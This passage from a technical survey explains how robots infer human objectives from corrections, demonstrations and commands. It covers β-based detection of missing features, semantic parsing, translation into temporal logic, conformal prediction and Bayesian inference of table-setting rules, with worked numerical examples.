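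A low β under one set of weights means that the person does not seem to be pursuing that objective. If β is low under every set of weights, her push looks random to the robot. People seldom push robots at random, so she probably wants something outside the hypothesis space. A low β also limits how far the push can mislead the robot, because at β = 0 every objective gives the push the same probability and the weights stay at their prior.

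The comparison only works if all the weight vectors have the same magnitude. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so without this restriction the size of β would be arbitrary.

In a small invented example, the robot has two features, closeness to a laptop and closeness to the person. It considers two hypotheses, that she wants the cup away from the laptop or that she wants it away from herself. She can push towards or away from the laptop, towards or away from herself, and up or down, all with equal effort. Pushing towards or away from the laptop or herself changes the corresponding feature by 1. Pushing down moves the cup 0.2 further from the laptop, and pushing up moves it 0.2 nearer. The robot allows β to be 3 or 0.1 and starts with all four combinations of hypothesis and β equally likely.

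| She wants the cup away from | β | Chance of pushing down | Posterior after that push | Chance of pushing away from the laptop | Posterior after that push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop | 3 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| The laptop | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Herself | 3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Herself | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

She wants the cup near the table, so she pushes down. A robot with β fixed at 3 raises the probability of the laptop hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.64 after one push and to 0.95 after five. A robot that infers β puts that probability at 0.54 after one push and 0.53 after five, while its probability that β is 0.1 rises to 0.74 and then 0.99. If she had pushed directly away from the laptop, this second robot would have given the laptop hypothesis a probability of 0.83 after one push.

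The full calculation is too slow for a robot that must react while someone is pushing it. For live corrections, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort:

β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²))

where u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ is how much the person dislikes effort. Take λ = 1 and a push of strength 5. If a push of strength 1 would have had the same effect on the features, β is 7/48, or about 0.15. If it would have taken a push of strength 4.8, β is about 1.8. The robot turns β into a probability that one of its features explains the push, and multiplies the usual update by that probability. To calibrate this step, the researchers used recorded pushes whose purpose they knew.

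### Tests on a seven-joint arm

In the first tests, twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

The method at first worked as intended. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β on the correct weights. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, an objective that none of the features captured, the posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

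It failed when people received the same request but started from another position. Some of them also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what they cared about. The others passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. When all twelve were pooled, the robot had low confidence but still slightly favoured the laptop as the explanation.

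The robot also had trouble with a feature it did have. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the mathematically best path drops to the table at once and stays there. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all twelve to identify the right weights clearly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people act.

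Another twelve people each pushed the moving arm to correct it, and the robot recorded the pushes without learning from them. The estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). Pushes about missing features still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned something false from those pushes.

The main user study had twelve new participants, ten of whom had a technical background, and compared a fixed β with an estimated one. Each person corrected an arm that either carried a cup too high above the table or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in only half the tasks. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, so everyone had the same objective.

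When the feature was missing, estimating β gave significantly lower regret, measured here as the gap in features between the robot's path and the desired one (p = 0.001). The weights also moved around less (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. Participants reported less unintended learning with estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is to be expected, because a robot that ignores a push about a missing feature still carries the cup too high.

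### When a wrong objective fits well

The biggest limitation, according to Bobu and colleagues, is that a wrong objective can fit the evidence quite well. The laptop demonstrations showed this with only three features. With thirty, nearly any push would efficiently change some combination of them, so β would be high and the robot would confidently learn the wrong objective. If the fit is slightly worse, the effect of the missing feature looks like ordinary human noise. Each input may fit some hypothesis, so it takes many varied inputs to reveal that no single hypothesis fits them all. A designer who enlarges the hypothesis space to avoid misspecification therefore also makes any remaining misspecification harder to detect.

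Even if the true objective is in the hypothesis space, a robot can infer the wrong one by misjudging what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one. If the expensive packet is the only one the shopper considers, they buy it with probability 1 whatever their preferences, so the purchase is no evidence of what they like. A robot that assumes they compared both packets mistakenly includes the larger one in the Boltzmann formula's sum over alternatives, and infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

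Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds containing lava. They classified the errors by how the robot's assumed set of options overlapped with the person's real set, and by whether the person had access to the best option. The mistake usually did no harm, and the median regret was zero in every class. Average regret was highest, at 2.059, when each set contained options missing from the other and only the robot's set contained the best option. The maximum in that class was 24.7. When the robot's set contained all the person's options plus the best one, the average was 0.228.

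In one example from the worst class, the simulated person dislikes both lava and long journeys but has only two bad routes, and takes the slightly better one. The robot assumes that the person could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, and it doesn't consider any route worse than the one it saw. It concludes that the person wants the journey to be as long and cross as much lava as possible. Estimating β probably wouldn't reveal the mistake, because someone who loved lava and long journeys would have chosen the same route from those the robot considers.

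Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming, when in doubt, that people have many options. That makes the worst class less likely, although a generous assumption can also mislead, as in the case of the peanut shopper. They tested only demonstrations, but a pragmatic listener makes a similar assumption about which words the speaker could have used. If Alice had no word for "all", her saying that she ate "some" of the cookies would not suggest that any were left.

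### Adding a feature after deployment

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask a person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a low β prompts the robot to ask for *feature traces*, in which a person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away in a different direction each time.

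Because the feature should fall steadily along a trace, every pair of points on it gives a comparison. A trace of 39 points, about the average in the experiments, yields 741 of them. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot adds it to the list with a weight of zero. The robot then uses the push it couldn't explain to update the weights again. On a real arm, with an expert teaching, this gave more accurate rewards than learning from full demonstrations in all three tasks. In one of those tasks, the missing feature was distance to the table.

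Twelve people without expertise in the method then taught features in a simulator, and their results were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. But all twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. The study did not test whether people can work out what the robot lacks, or how they would teach something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn their features before anyone corrects them. In both papers, people teach the robot by guiding it physically or in simulation, without using language.

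Some recent systems use language to choose among features the robot already has. In the cone-and-puddle driving scene from Abi Nader and colleagues, the error fell from 0.59 to 0.30 when a language model decided only which features a push concerned. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to instructions paired with demonstrations. A language model marks which of 19 numbers describing the scene matter for an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and training penalizes the reward model for depending on the others. A comparison method that used language without these marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well.

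If the instruction is only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. It often marked too many numbers as relevant, and even with clear instructions, about a fifth of those it marked were irrelevant. Although such a system can ignore an irrelevant laptop, it can't respond to a dog if none of its 19 numbers describe the dog.

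Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for neglected features in the demonstrations. A feature that people care about should vary little across demonstrations, so wide variation suggests that its role in the reward is still uncertain. The robot names the uncertain features in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. This improved the inferred rewards in simulation and with a real arm. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of signal but collects people's preferences instead of demonstrations. Both methods resolve uncertainty about features already on the list, so they address identifiability more than a missing objective.

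*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* adds features from typed corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o first judges whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It can then widen the feature, for instance from laptops to all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter. Language is used only to choose the features, and their weights are learned from demonstrations. One sentence can reveal a missing feature that might take many pushes on the arm to detect, because the sentence names the laptop.

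In seven simulated navigation problems, this system scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once gave erratic scores, from 0.64 to 0.99. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated the full system significantly better at understanding their intent than either of the restricted methods, though the researchers had again assigned them their preferences.

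The system depends on the language model's common sense, which works well for widely shared preferences but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. Those are also the preferences a designer is most likely to have left out.

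## Translating robot commands into logical forms, from grammars to language models

The features in a weighted sum usually don't represent order, so they lose the "then" in "Water the plants, then lock the door, and stay off the rug." A *logical form*, which is an expression in a formal language, can preserve it. *Semantic parsing* translates ordinary sentences into such expressions, and researchers built semantic parsers for robots well before large language models. Most of these parsers return a single expression for each command, and the robot acts as if that expression were certainly right.

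### Parsing a route command

*Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System* (Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated robot that learned to follow spoken-style directions through buildings it had no map of. Its parser translates English into Robot Control Language, a small programming language with terms for moving, turning, counting, looping and checking whether a place is a room, a hallway or a junction.

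The parser relies on a *combinatory categorial grammar*. Such a grammar keeps both the syntax and the meaning of words in its dictionary and needs only a few rules for combining them, as *Learning and Executing Re-usable Behaviour Trees from Natural Language Instruction* (2021) explains. Each dictionary entry has a category that shows what it can combine with. S stands for a sentence, N for a noun and NP for a noun phrase. An entry of category S/NP forms a sentence with a noun phrase on its right, and one of category S\S forms a sentence with another sentence on its left. For "go to the second junction and go left", the learned parser used these entries:

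| Words | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| go to | S/NP | move forward |
| the | NP/NP | (adds nothing) |
| second | NP/N | do x twice |
| junction | N | do y until at a junction |
| and | (S\S)/S | do g, then f |
| go left | S | turn left |

The parser combines them in five steps.

1. "Second" takes "junction" and gives "twice, do y until at a junction". The slot y is still empty.
2. "The" leaves this unchanged.
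3. "Go to" fills the slot, which gives "twice, move forward until at a junction". This is now a complete sentence.
4. "And" takes "go left" and gives "do g, then turn left", with g empty.
5. The first sentence fills g. The result is "twice, move forward until at a junction; then turn left".

The word "go" means moving in one half of the command and turning in the other. The parser learned this difference from pairs of English sentences and robot programs, without labels showing which word matched which part of the program.

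Most sentences have more than one possible parse, so the parser gives each a probability:

p(z, y | x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x, y, z))

Here x is the sentence, z is the program, and y is the series of steps that leads from the sentence to the program. The features φ record which dictionary entries the steps use and which terms appear together in the program. The formula looks like Boltzmann choice, but the weights θ measure how well words fit meanings, not what the speaker likes.

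Matuszek and colleagues trained and tested the parser on 418 route instructions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.8% on sentences held out of training, counting only exact matches with a human-written program. They then had the simulated robot follow directions through an unfamiliar building, using sentences from people who had contributed none of the training data. A run succeeded only if the robot reached the right place by the described route. The robot succeeded on 66.3% of short routes, each described in one sentence, and on 48.9% of longer ones, which averaged five sentences.

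If every sentence failed independently at the one-sentence rate, only about 13% of five-sentence routes would succeed. The second figure is better than that, so the failures must have clustered. Matuszek and colleagues suggest that one or two unusual phrasings may have caused every route that contained them to fail.

### Matching phrases and checking outcomes

Stefanie Tellex and colleagues took another approach in 2011, and *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (2017) describes a later version of it. Their system searches the robot's surroundings for things that fit each phrase, rather than writing a program. Given "Put the tire pallet on the truck", a robotic forklift needs an object for "the tire pallet", another for "the truck", a place for "on the truck" and a movement for the whole command. A learned function scores how well each phrase fits its candidate, and the system picks the combination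 whose scores have the highest product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pallet fits "the tire pallet" with a score of 0.9 but is already on the truck, so moving it fits "put" at only 0.3. A second pallet fits the phrase at 0.6, and moving it fits "put" at 0.8. Multiplying each pallet's scores gives 0.27 and 0.48, so the forklift takes the second pallet. The surroundings help determine what the words refer to. But the output is a particular path for particular objects, so the system has to search again if someone rearranges the yard.

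In 2013, Yoav Artzi and Luke Zettlemoyer kept the grammar but changed the training data so that an expert no longer had to write a logical form for every sentence. During learning, their system executed each candidate logical form and compared the resulting path with a recorded one. Recorded paths are easier to collect than expert annotations, but the identifiability problem arises again because a wrong logical form can produce the right path. If the only chair in the room is three steps ahead, "go to the chair" and "go forward three steps" produce the same path.

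Carrying out every candidate is also slow. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* speeds up learning by checking candidates only against the states before and after the command. A system trained this way can't learn from the route between them, so it suits commands about end results.

### Commands as evidence about a goal

MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, objected that a sequence of actions is often specific to one situation, so their system translates a command into a reward function and leaves the actions to a planner. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* describes this approach as machine translation in which logical functions are both the target language and the reward. The system is trained on English commands paired with demonstrations.

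The underlying model, which treats a command as the result of four choices, goes back to *Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014). A companion paper, *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues), spells it out for a simulated home with three rooms (red, green and blue) and two chairs (yellow and blue).

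1. A *lifted task*, which is a goal condition with blanks, such as "object ?o is in room ?r". The reward is 1 when the condition holds after a step and 0 otherwise.
2. A *grounded task*, which fills the blanks, for instance with the yellow chair and the red room. Two chairs and three rooms allow six grounded tasks.
3. *Binding constraints*, which are true descriptions of the chosen things, such as "?o is yellow" and "?r is red".
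4. English words for the lifted task and the constraints.

The model treats all permitted options in the first three choices as equally likely. For the fourth it uses IBM Model 2, an early machine-translation method that learns how often one word translates into another and how word positions line up. The system writes the logic out as a string, "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room", and handles it like a sentence in a foreign language. The posterior over grounded tasks is then

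P(t | e, s) ∝ Σ_l P(l | s) P(t | s, l) Σ_c P(c | s, l, t) P(e | l, c)

where e is the English command, s the starting state, l the lifted task, t the grounded task and c the constraints. This is Bayes' rule for an instruction, with goal conditions as the hypotheses.

Suppose a robot is told to "take the yellow chair to the red room", and the only doubt is whether the speaker means the yellow chair or the blue one. The speaker describes the chair by colour or by shape, with equal probability. The probability of these exact words is 0.06 if the constraint is "yellow" and 0.002 otherwise, which averages to 0.031 for the yellow chair and 0.002 for the blue one. The two chairs start out equally likely, so the command raises the yellow chair's probability to 94%. If the speaker had said only "take the chair", each would have stayed at about 50%, and the robot would have had a reason to ask which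 one was meant.

Demonstrations aren't labelled with their goals, so the system uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from behaviour, to estimate how probable each task is from the demonstrator's actions. It pairs the command with every candidate logical string, weights each pair by the probability of the corresponding task, and trains the translation model on the weighted pairs. After a single demonstration with a yellow chair and a red room, the word "yellow" might refer to the chair or the room, but demonstrations with other colours resolve the ambiguity.

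The 2015 system worked in new environments and on a robot whose actions differed from those in training, where replaying a stored action sequence could not have worked. In notes on the project's code, *commandsToTasks*, MacGlashan says to expect about 85% accuracy on a set of crowdworkers' commands. That test reuses the training data, so accuracy on new commands was probably lower.

The companion paper replaces demonstrations with a trainer who rewards or punishes the agent as it works. With the paper's settings, rewarding an action multiplies by nine the odds of a task for which that action was right against one for which it was wrong. One of the researchers trained the agent on seven commands, and it interpreted four of them correctly before any feedback, one probably by luck. The result is preliminary, but the posterior works as intended, with the agent starting on the most probable task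 and switching if feedback makes another more probable.

That agent had two lifted tasks, taking an object to a room and going to a room. If its trainer had said, "Take the chair to the red room, but not through the blue one", the second half of the command could not have affected the goal it inferred. A designer can add more goal conditions, but the resulting rewards are still Markov, so they can't require the agent to water the plants before locking the door unless the state records which it did first.

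### The example sentence in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic can state that requirement directly. One translation of the sentence to the household robot is

F locked ∧ (¬locked U watered) ∧ G ¬rug

- F locked means that the door is locked at some step.
- ¬locked U watered means that the door stays unlocked until the plants are watered, and that they do get watered. No separate "F watered" is necessary.
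- G ¬rug means that the robot is never on the rug, either during the chores or afterwards.

The formula is stricter in places than a listener would be. If the door is already locked when the robot starts and the plants are dry, the middle part is false at the first step, and no plan can satisfy the formula. A person would water the plants and leave the door alone. The last part also makes the formula impossible to satisfy if the robot starts on the rug. The formula is also lax about the lock. F locked only requires the door to be locked at one moment, so the robot may unlock it a step later. To require that the door eventually stays locked, the translator would have to write F G locked.

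Early neural translators learned to write such formulas from examples. A *sequence-to-sequence* model reads the words of a command and outputs the formula one symbol at a time. In 2018, Nakul Gopalan and colleagues trained one on commands for a small simulated indoor world. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model reached 95.51% accuracy there. But the data contained only a handful of formula structures, and the model needed new training data for each new environment.

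Liu and colleagues avoided the retraining by separating place names from the formula's structure. Their system, Lang2LTL, handles "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank" in three stages.

1. GPT-4 finds the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system compares each phrase with the entries in a map database and picks the closest, here a Walmart and a Chase branch. It replaces the phrases with letters, which leaves "Go to A, but only after visiting B".
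3. A smaller language model, T5, translates this into F A ∧ (¬A U B). The system then puts the real places back.

The result has the same structure as the first two parts of the household formula, with the store in place of the door and the bank in place of the plants. Because the third stage's input contains no street names, it can be trained on commands from any city and used in cities absent from its training data.

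Lang2LTL translated 81.83% of commands correctly in 21 cities that were new to it. Its first two stages, finding the phrases and matching them to the map, each worked about 98% of the time, so most errors came from the third stage, which produces the formula structure. The researchers also tested this stage on structures missing from its training data. Accuracy fell for every model, and most sharply for the fine-tuned ones, which had been the most accurate on paraphrases. Their most common mistake was to produce a valid formula that matched none of the known types.

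Liu and colleagues tested Lang2LTL on a four-legged robot in two indoor spaces and report that it translated 52 commands correctly. Twelve of these were impossible to carry out, such as going to the counter while never visiting it, and the planner detected this and stopped. A rival system that wrote Python code handled only 23 of the 52 acceptably. However, it did follow "visit counter at least six times", which Lang2LTL got wrong. Lang2LTL's training formulas went up to five places or visits.

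### How accurate translation is now

Benchmarks differ so much that a single figure for current accuracy would be misleading. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tested several systems on commands whose meaning depends on context. It counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula, even when written differently.

| System | Well-formed | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
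| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Lang2LTL | 41.2% | 2.1% |

Lang2LTL's accuracy is 2.1% here and 81.83% on its own benchmark. The general-purpose models in this table are from 2024, so it doesn't show what today's best models can do. The gap between the two columns still matters because software can check whether a formula is well-formed but not whether it matches what the speaker meant.

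*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic through Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better picture of recent general-purpose models. With a few examples in the prompt and no special training, they translated a substantial portion of a set of written system requirements well enough for practical use. They did best when a requirement divided clearly into a trigger, a response and a time span. On one requirement, though, models often reversed the if-then, producing a formula that was well-formed and contained all the right words but had the wrong meaning. In an invented example, the same mistake would turn "If the alarm sounds, stop" into "If you stop, the alarm sounds".

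A robot may not be able to run a large model on board or connect to one elsewhere. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) avoid generating text. They adapted a small classifier, with 421 million parameters, that answers questions by choosing from a list of options. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", it needs to answer only four questions: whether there is a place to visit, which one, whether there is a place to avoid, and which one. A fixed procedure then turns the answers into the formula F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2.

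For more deeply nested commands, a second version builds the formula from the outside in. Suppose that each time the robot is at street 5, it must avoid parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. The classifier first chooses G, then an if-then arrow, then street_5 and U for the two sides of the arrow, then ¬ and house_4, and finally parking_lot_2. These five passes give G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)). An early mistake carries over to everything below it in the formula.

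On three benchmarks, these translators matched or beat the best language models that run locally, at up to a tenth of the running time and energy. On the mine rover benchmark, they made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model. They also handled temporal patterns absent from training, which Lang2LTL had handled poorly.

### One command, two formulas

All of these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that each command has one correct formula. "Go to the bank, then the store" has at least two plausible formulas, both of which follow standard patterns in Lang2LTL's training data. A *sequence visit*, F(bank ∧ F store), requires a visit to the store at some point after the bank. An *ordered visit*, F store ∧ (¬store U bank), also forbids visiting the store before the bank.

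| Route | Sequence visit | Ordered visit |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, store | satisfied | satisfied |
| Store, bank, store | satisfied | violated |
| Store, bank | violated | violated |

The readings differ only on the second route, which matters if the quickest way to the bank leads past the store. Someone who just wants both errands done in a sensible order won't mind. Someone who wants a cheque paid in before the robot buys anything might not mind either, as long as it doesn't shop on the way. But if the robot is carrying medicine that must not pass through a crowded shop, the user cares mainly about the order.

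Suppose a parser gives the sequence visit a probability of 0.55 and the ordered visit 0.45. If it returns only the more probable formula, the planner gets the same input as if the probabilities had been 0.99 and 0.01. The planner then has no basis for asking a question or for choosing a slightly longer route that would satisfy both readings. If the owner later complains about the detour past the store, the complaint can't raise the probability of the second reading, because discarding that reading had the same effect as giving it a prior of zero.

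A designer can also make the choice before anyone speaks. The question-answering translator of Schön and colleagues always maps "visit street 5, then house 4" to the sequence visit pattern, regardless of who says it or why. For the household robot, that pattern gives F(watered ∧ F locked), which would let the robot lock the door, unlock it, water the plants and lock up again. A designer could add the stricter pattern to the catalogue, but the classifier would then have to choose between the two patterns from the words alone.

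Several of these systems calculate probabilities and then throw them away. The classifier gives one for each answer, but the translator keeps only the most probable, and its designers set out to build something that never asks the user for clarification. Lang2LTL picks at random between two branches of Starbucks that match a phrase equally well, though Liu and colleagues say the robot should really ask. Matuszek and colleagues' parser can return a ranked list of programs, and they suggest using lower-ranked ones as a fallback or combining the list with what the robot perceives. MacGlashan's model goes furthest, with a full posterior over the goals on its list. (Other researchers have calculated posteriors over temporal-logic formulas, but from demonstrations and not from commands.)

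Keeping probabilities helps only if they are reliable. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses *conformal prediction*, a way of turning a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the correct one at a guaranteed rate. In its simplest form, a designer collects 99 commands with known formulas and, for each, subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave the correct formula. For a 90% guarantee, the 90th smallest of these numbers becomes the cutoff. If it is 0.8, the system keeps every formula with a probability of at least 0.2 for each new command. For the bank command, it would keep both readings, at 0.55 and 0.45, and the robot would ask which was meant. For a command with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.05, it would keep only the first, and the robot would act without asking.

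*ConformalNL2LTL* combines this idea with language models that work together on a translation, and asks the user for help when uncertainty remains. It reached user-specified success rates and seldom needed help. The guarantee holds on average over commands that resemble those used to set the cutoff, so the success rate may be lower for someone with unusual phrasing. The guarantee is also for agreement with the formulas that annotators wrote. If they always wrote "then" as a sequence visit, a well-trained model would be confident in that reading and would not ask the owner with the medicine.

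### What the vocabulary leaves out

Schön and colleagues call the set of formulas that a translator can output its *range*. A translator is *complete* for a set of formulas if its range contains an equivalent of every formula in the set. The range corresponds to the hypothesis space in Bayesian inference, so training cannot make up for a formula that is missing from it.

However, completeness is relative to a set that the designer chooses. The same paper's definition of accuracy assumes that the set of formulas suitable for a robot already includes whatever its user intends. This is reasonable for comparing translators, but a translator can be complete in this sense and still be unable to express what a particular owner wants.

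A logical language's basic terms limit what any translation into it can express. Robot Control Language has words for rooms, hallways and junctions, so no combination of them means "keep to the carpet". Lang2LTL can refer only to places in its map database. Temporal logic allows infinitely many formulas about the household robot, but if the only propositions are "watered", "locked" and "rug", none of those formulas can refer to the dog. The owner who wants the dog left alone gets G ¬rug, which would count as a perfect translation by every measure in this section.

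Letting the system coin new terms only partly solves the problem. Some translators create propositions from the command, so that "street 5" becomes street_5, and a language model could just as easily write G ¬disturbs_dog. The robot would need a labelling function to determine, from its cameras and other sensors, when it is disturbing a dog. Existing terms need such a function too. If the function labels "watered" as true whenever the pump has run for ten seconds, the robot can satisfy the formula even when its tank is empty.

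## Inferring temporal rules: setting a dinner table

When a translator returns a single formula, the robot can't tell how likely the other readings were. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) keep many LTL formulas and infer a posterior probability for each. Their system uses no language and infers the rules for setting a dinner table from demonstrations by people.

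### Always, eventually and before

Every formula in the hypothesis space joins clauses of three kinds with "and".

- *Always*: G p. For example, the person's hands never touch the centrepiece.
- *Eventually*: c → F a. If condition c holds, task a gets done. If soup is on the menu, the bowl ends up on the table.
- *Before*: c → (¬b U a). If condition c holds, task b stays undone until task a is done. The bowl has to wait for the plate.

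The household formula, F locked ∧ (¬locked U watered) ∧ G ¬rug, has one clause of each kind. The designer supplies the propositions, the labelling function and the conditions, whose values are fixed before the task starts. The system infers only which clauses belong in the formula.

The prior includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause independently with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues tried three priors for the orderings. The counts below are for their eight-piece table setting.

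- *One chain*: all the tasks follow a single fixed sequence. There are 40,320 possibilities.
- *Sets of chains*: the tasks fall into separate sequences, with no constraints between them. There are 394,353.
- *Forests*: one task can come before several others that are free among themselves. There are 4,782,969.

With the other clauses included, the forest prior covers about 2.4 billion formulas. The system can't check them all, so it takes 10,000 samples in a random walk that visits probable formulas more often.

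The template still excludes many ordinary rules. It has no "or" between tasks, so it can't express that either a glass or a mug will do. It also can't count, set a deadline, or express a rule that is triggered partway through, such as "if you spill something, wipe it up before you go on", unless the designer adds a proposition that already tracks the spill. The priors exclude more rules, because in a chain or a forest, two tasks that both come before a third must be in a fixed order. So no formula can require the robot to water the plants and close the window, in either order, before it locks the door. If people demonstrated both orders, the system would have to drop one of the two requirements or treat some of the demonstrations as violations.

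### Why an extra rule doubles the likelihood

Bayes' rule also requires the probability of a demonstration given a formula. This probability depends on the room and the person, but Shah and colleagues wanted a likelihood they could use without modeling either, so they based it on the number of clauses in the formula.

A formula with N clauses allows 2^N combinations of true and false, and they treat these as equally likely. Only one combination makes every clause true. A teacher who follows the formula is therefore choosing from a fraction 1/2^N of all executions, which makes each of those executions 2^N times as likely as it would be at random. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas with N₁ and N₂ clauses, then

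P(demonstration | φ₁) / P(demonstration | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂

Each extra clause that the demonstration satisfies doubles the formula's likelihood. A formula that the demonstration violates gets a small fixed value instead.

Suppose the only question is whether the fork has to go down before the spoon. With two tasks, the sets-of-chains prior gives probability 0.35 to each order and 0.30 to "either order". Someone doesn't care about the order but happens to put the fork down first every time. If a single violation rules a formula out, the posterior changes as follows.

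| Demonstrations | Fork before spoon | Either order | Spoon before fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |

Ten demonstrations multiply the odds of the false rule by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Even if a sceptical designer gave the rule a prior probability of one in a thousand, its posterior probability would be about 51%.

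That factor would be right if people without a rule tossed a coin each time, since ten forks in a row would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance. But people have habits, and if the forks are nearer or the person learned to lay a table that way, the tenth demonstration adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

The calculation also treats the clauses as independent, which they aren't. If the plate comes before the bowl and the bowl before the mug, the plate must come before the mug, yet the formula counts this as a third clause. A full sequence of eight pieces contains 28 "before" clauses, so one demonstration multiplies its likelihood by 2²⁸, about 268 million. Someone placing the pieces at random would produce that sequence once in 40,320 tries, so the likelihood overstates the evidence for a full sequence by a factor of more than 6,600 with each demonstration.

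Shah and colleagues also tried a likelihood that treats all satisfied formulas alike instead of rewarding restrictive ones. It favoured simple, uninformative formulas that already had a high prior. In their test with a fixed order of visits, the likelihood that counts clauses was better at recovering the complete formula.

### What the demonstrations taught

That test was one of three in a simulated two-dimensional space, where an agent had to visit certain points and avoid threats. In one test, the agent visited four points in a fixed order. The forest prior did better with few demonstrations, but with more, only the sets-of-chains prior recovered the exact formula. In another, three of five points had a fixed order, and with ten or more demonstrations the true formula ranked among the top five under both priors. In the third, the five points had no fixed order, and the true formula ranked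 first under both priors with ten or more demonstrations.

For the dinner table, six people gave 71 demonstrations while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and their wrists. The true formula required them to keep their wrists away from the centrepiece, to place every piece that the meal called for, and to put down the dinner plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. The sets-of-chains prior always had this formula among its top five. The forest prior added orderings that the true formula didn't contain. With all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula included an extra rule that the fork had to go down before the spoon. People had followed this order in all but four demonstrations, or 94% of the time. Shah and colleagues had set the penalty so that one violation would cancel the evidence from four satisfying demonstrations, but that evidently wasn't enough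 to keep this habit out of the formula.

With fewer demonstrations, the top formula can be missing a rule instead. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) chose the posterior after 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas. The true one was the fourth most probable, and the most probable one lacked an ordering that the task required. A robot that kept only the top formula could therefore set the table wrongly, whereas one that plans with all 25 can take the missing rule into account.

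The expected similarity between this posterior and the true formula was 85%. Similarity is the number of clauses that two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. Every clause has the same weight, so a formula with eleven of the twelve true clauses and no others scores 92%, even if the missing clause is the one that prevents the bowl from ending up under the plate.

The last test used 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had marked as successes or failures on three objectives. On held-out exercises, the sets-of-chains prior gave weighted F1 scores of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 for the three objectives. Neural networks scored 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 because they learned to predict the most common outcome every time. They are a weak baseline with so few exercises.

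One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The inferred formula included this, but it also required the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters, which often accompanied success but was not part of the objective. An expert can read such a formula and delete the extra clause. Removing it with more data would require successful exercises in which more enemy fighters survived, since failed exercises wouldn't rule it out.

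### Asking about the doubtful case

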